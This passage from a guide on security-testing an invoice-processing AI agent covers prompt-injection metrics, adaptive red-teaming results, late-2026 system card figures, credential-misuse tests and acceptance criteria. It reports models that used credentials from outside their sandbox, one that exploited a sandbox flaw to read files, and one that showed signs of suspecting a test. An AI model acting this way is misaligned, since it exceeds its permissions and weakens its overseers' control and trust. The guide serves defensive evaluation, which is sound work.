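- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose that in 100 cases the invoice agent does Dana's task cleanly in 70, makes the attacker's payment in 5 and gets stuck in 25. Its attack success rate is 5%, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the finance department would have succeeded in 30 cases. A supplier who quotes only the attack success rate leaves out the 25 cases in which the agent got stuck.

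A low attack success rate can also result from an agent's incompetence. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't make the payment when Dana asks for it, its failure to make it for an attacker isn't evidence that its defences work.

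For its own trials, the invoice company could combine 20 common requests with five attacker goals and three places to hide the attacker's text: an email, a PDF invoice and a comment in an invoice record. This would give 300 cases. The company should report results separately for each place, because a model that resists instructions in email may still follow them elsewhere. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo to study whether security comparisons made on one attack surface hold on another.

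The company should also count the harmful actions the model attempts separately from those that take effect. If the model tries to pay a stranger and the gateway blocks the payment, the access control has worked even though the model has failed. If the company recorded only "no successful attacks", it would miss that failure until somebody loosened the rule.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can miss serious weaknesses, as a well-known test from January 2025 showed. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against the same model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside.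 The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's systems.

That model is long out of date, but the problem isn't limited to it. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). A defence's original test results are therefore weak evidence if its developers tried only attacks that already existed.

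Public competitions are one way to get attackers who adapt. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models' security varied widely and that more capable models weren't always more secure. Attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. If the invoice company switches to a cheaper model, it should expect old attacks to start working again.

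A finance department can't organise a contest, but it can pay someone to attack the agent for a few days. The attacker should know about the defences, see the agent's responses and be able to revise the emails. The company should keep every attack that works and repeat it after each change. If the repeated attacks fail, that shows only that the weaknesses already found haven't returned.

### Results from late 2026

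Current models are much harder to hijack than those of 2024, though how much harder depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for the same model against several kinds of attack. Some come from a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. The others come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves with practice.

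| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Attacker succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% of the time, within 15 attempts |
| Shade on coding tasks | 9.26% | In 31 of 40 scenarios, within 200 attempts |
| A stronger Shade on the same tasks | 56.87% | In 38 of 40 scenarios |
| The stronger Shade, with probes switched on | 12.80% | In 36 of 40 scenarios |

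The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. They cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still got through in almost as many scenarios as without the probes. They therefore mostly slow down an attacker who can keep trying.

The stronger Shade is a highly permissive test, as Anthropic says, because Shade had practised on the same scenarios it was then tested on. An outsider attacking the invoice company couldn't do that. The tool-use tasks in the fixed benchmark are the closest to the invoice agent's, and no attack on them succeeded within 15 attempts. But the adaptive attacks covered only coding and operating a computer through its screen, so there is no comparable figure for an agent like Dana's under a determined attacker.

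One safeguard is a filter that sends a request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, when it detects cybersecurity content. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the harder test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them all. The company should therefore test the agent exactly as employees will use it, including any model that takes over when the main one is unavailable.

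Models from other developers did worse on the fixed benchmark. Attacks on the strongest of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, though Anthropic chose to publish the results.

Later models haven't ended the problem. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it refused malicious requests from its own user less often than any other model in the comparison. The invoice company's trials should therefore include a dishonest employee as well as a dishonest supplier. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office workflows, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out in October. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says it knows of no other benchmark that includes a successful attack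 on that model.

### Credentials within reach

Even without an attacker, an agent may also exceed its permissions if it finds a key that would help with its task. Anthropic measures this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

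This is a large improvement in a few months, but it isn't an access control. If the invoice agent handled 400 requests a day and behaved this way in 3.1% of them, it would use something it shouldn't about 12 times a day. The real figure would presumably be much lower, because the test is designed to elicit this behaviour and most invoice requests aren't. Suspicions of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic thinks this makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

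Training can encourage the habit by accident. Some of the practice environments Anthropic used to train Mythos 5.1 rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and the behaviour spread to environments outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. An outside partner then caught the finished model using a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. When the partner looked back, it found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw unnoticed. Anthropic points out that outside testers, not its own evaluations, caught both this case and the more serious break-ins during cybersecurity tests. That is a good reason for the invoice company to have someone other than the agent's developers run its trials.

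The company can test for this in two ways. The first is to search the agent's environment for anything that looks like a key. The environment passes only if the search finds none. The tester can then plant a decoy, a key that opens nothing but raises an alarm when someone tries it, and give the agent a task that it can't finish with its normal permissions. An agent whose ordinary calls all succeed has little reason to look for another way in. If the agent tries the decoy, the company learns that the model may use a key it finds when it is blocked, and that the alarm works.

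### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose none of the company's 300 attack cases succeeds. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This is the same calculation as for removing an approval. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

One per cent sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for 100 attempts at 1% comes to

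1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Even if no attack succeeds in 300 trials, an attacker could therefore still have a better than even chance of succeeding by the hundredth email. To keep that chance to 1%, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.01%, and showing this would take about 30,000 trials without a successful attack.

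Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they seldom are in practice. The company's 300 cases reuse the same 20 requests and five goals, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would. In a test of Claude models in a web browser, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on. If all 1,100 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.27%. If the ten attempts in each scenario are nearly repeats, only the 110 scenarios count, and the bound is 2.7%.

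The 2025 exercise shows the same effect for repeated attacks. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some goals must therefore have been much harder to achieve than others, which the average hid. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, partly because some are much more serious than others. A company may worry less about an agent that can be tricked into sending a harmless email 90% of the time than about one that gives away its files 5% of the time.

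Neither the 1% bound nor the 63% applies to a new kind of attack. The bound describes only attacks like those the testers thought to try. The 63% assumes that the hundredth email is as likely to succeed as the first, but an attacker who discovers a better method can raise the success rate from 11% to 81% in one step. More trials with the old attacks would make the bound more precise but no more relevant to a new attack.

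The direct tests have less of this weakness because their results don't depend on what misled the model. They can still miss a forbidden call that nobody tried, and they don't help against an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a change to the wrong due date.

### An acceptance table for the invoice agent

The company should set the pass conditions before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. For a direct test, a single failure should stop the launch, because software that wrongly allows a call once will usually do so again. Results from attack trials need more judgement. If the model attempts a forbidden payment and the gateway refuses it, the company can still launch, but someone should find out why the model tried. If an attack causes harm through permitted calls, the company should remove a tool or add an approval rather than just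 reword the prompt, and then repeat the trials.

The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not standards. Besides retesting when the events in the last column occur, the company should repeat all the tests every three months, since a vendor may change a model without much notice.

| Control | Test | Evidence | Pass condition | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each employee sees only their own records | 1,560 reads of colleagues' invoices and 40 reads of the employees' own, sent directly to the invoice service | The service's responses and log | All 1,560 refused and all 40 allowed | A change to the invoice service, its database or the way it assigns invoices |
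| Tokens work only where and when they should | Use an invoice token at the payment service, and an expired token at each service | The log of each service | All refused, while fresh tokens for the right service work | A new service or a change to the authorization server |
| Payment limits | Pay $5,000.00, $5,000.01 and no amount; make four payments of $5,000 at once | The test bank's ledger | Only the $5,000.00 payment and three of the four go through, on separate days | Any change to a payment rule |
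| Payments match invoices | Send the payment service $4,900 for an invoice of $1,800 | The test bank's ledger | Refused, while $1,800 goes through once | A change to the payment service |
| Approval covers one exact call | Change the amount after approval, then reuse an old approval | The ledger and the approval log | Both refused | A change to the gateway or the approval screen |
| No route around the gateway | Connect from the agent's environment to the database, the payment service and an outside address | The network log | No connection succeeds | A new tool or network rule |
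| No usable secrets within reach | Search the agent's environment, then plant a decoy key and set an impossible task | The search results and the alarm log | No real key found, and any use of the decoy raises the alarm | A new tool, model or file store |
| Suppliers' data stays separate | Draft a reply to Northfield from Brightwater's invoice, and another from its own | The test mail server | Only the reply from its own invoice leaves | A change to the data labels or the mail tool |
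| Withdrawal of access | Disable the agent in the middle of a task | The time of the last call that any service accepted | No accepted call more than five minutes later | A change to token lifetimes, or a real incident |
| Resistance to attack | 300 cases, plus several days of attacks by someone who knows the defences | The gateway's log and the state before and after each run | No harmful effect, and an explanation for every forbidden attempt | A new model, prompt or tool, or news of a new kind of attack |
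| Usefulness | 100 ordinary requests without an attack | The finished records, checked against the original documents | At least 95 correct, and no permitted call refused | Any change that tightens a rule or replaces the model |
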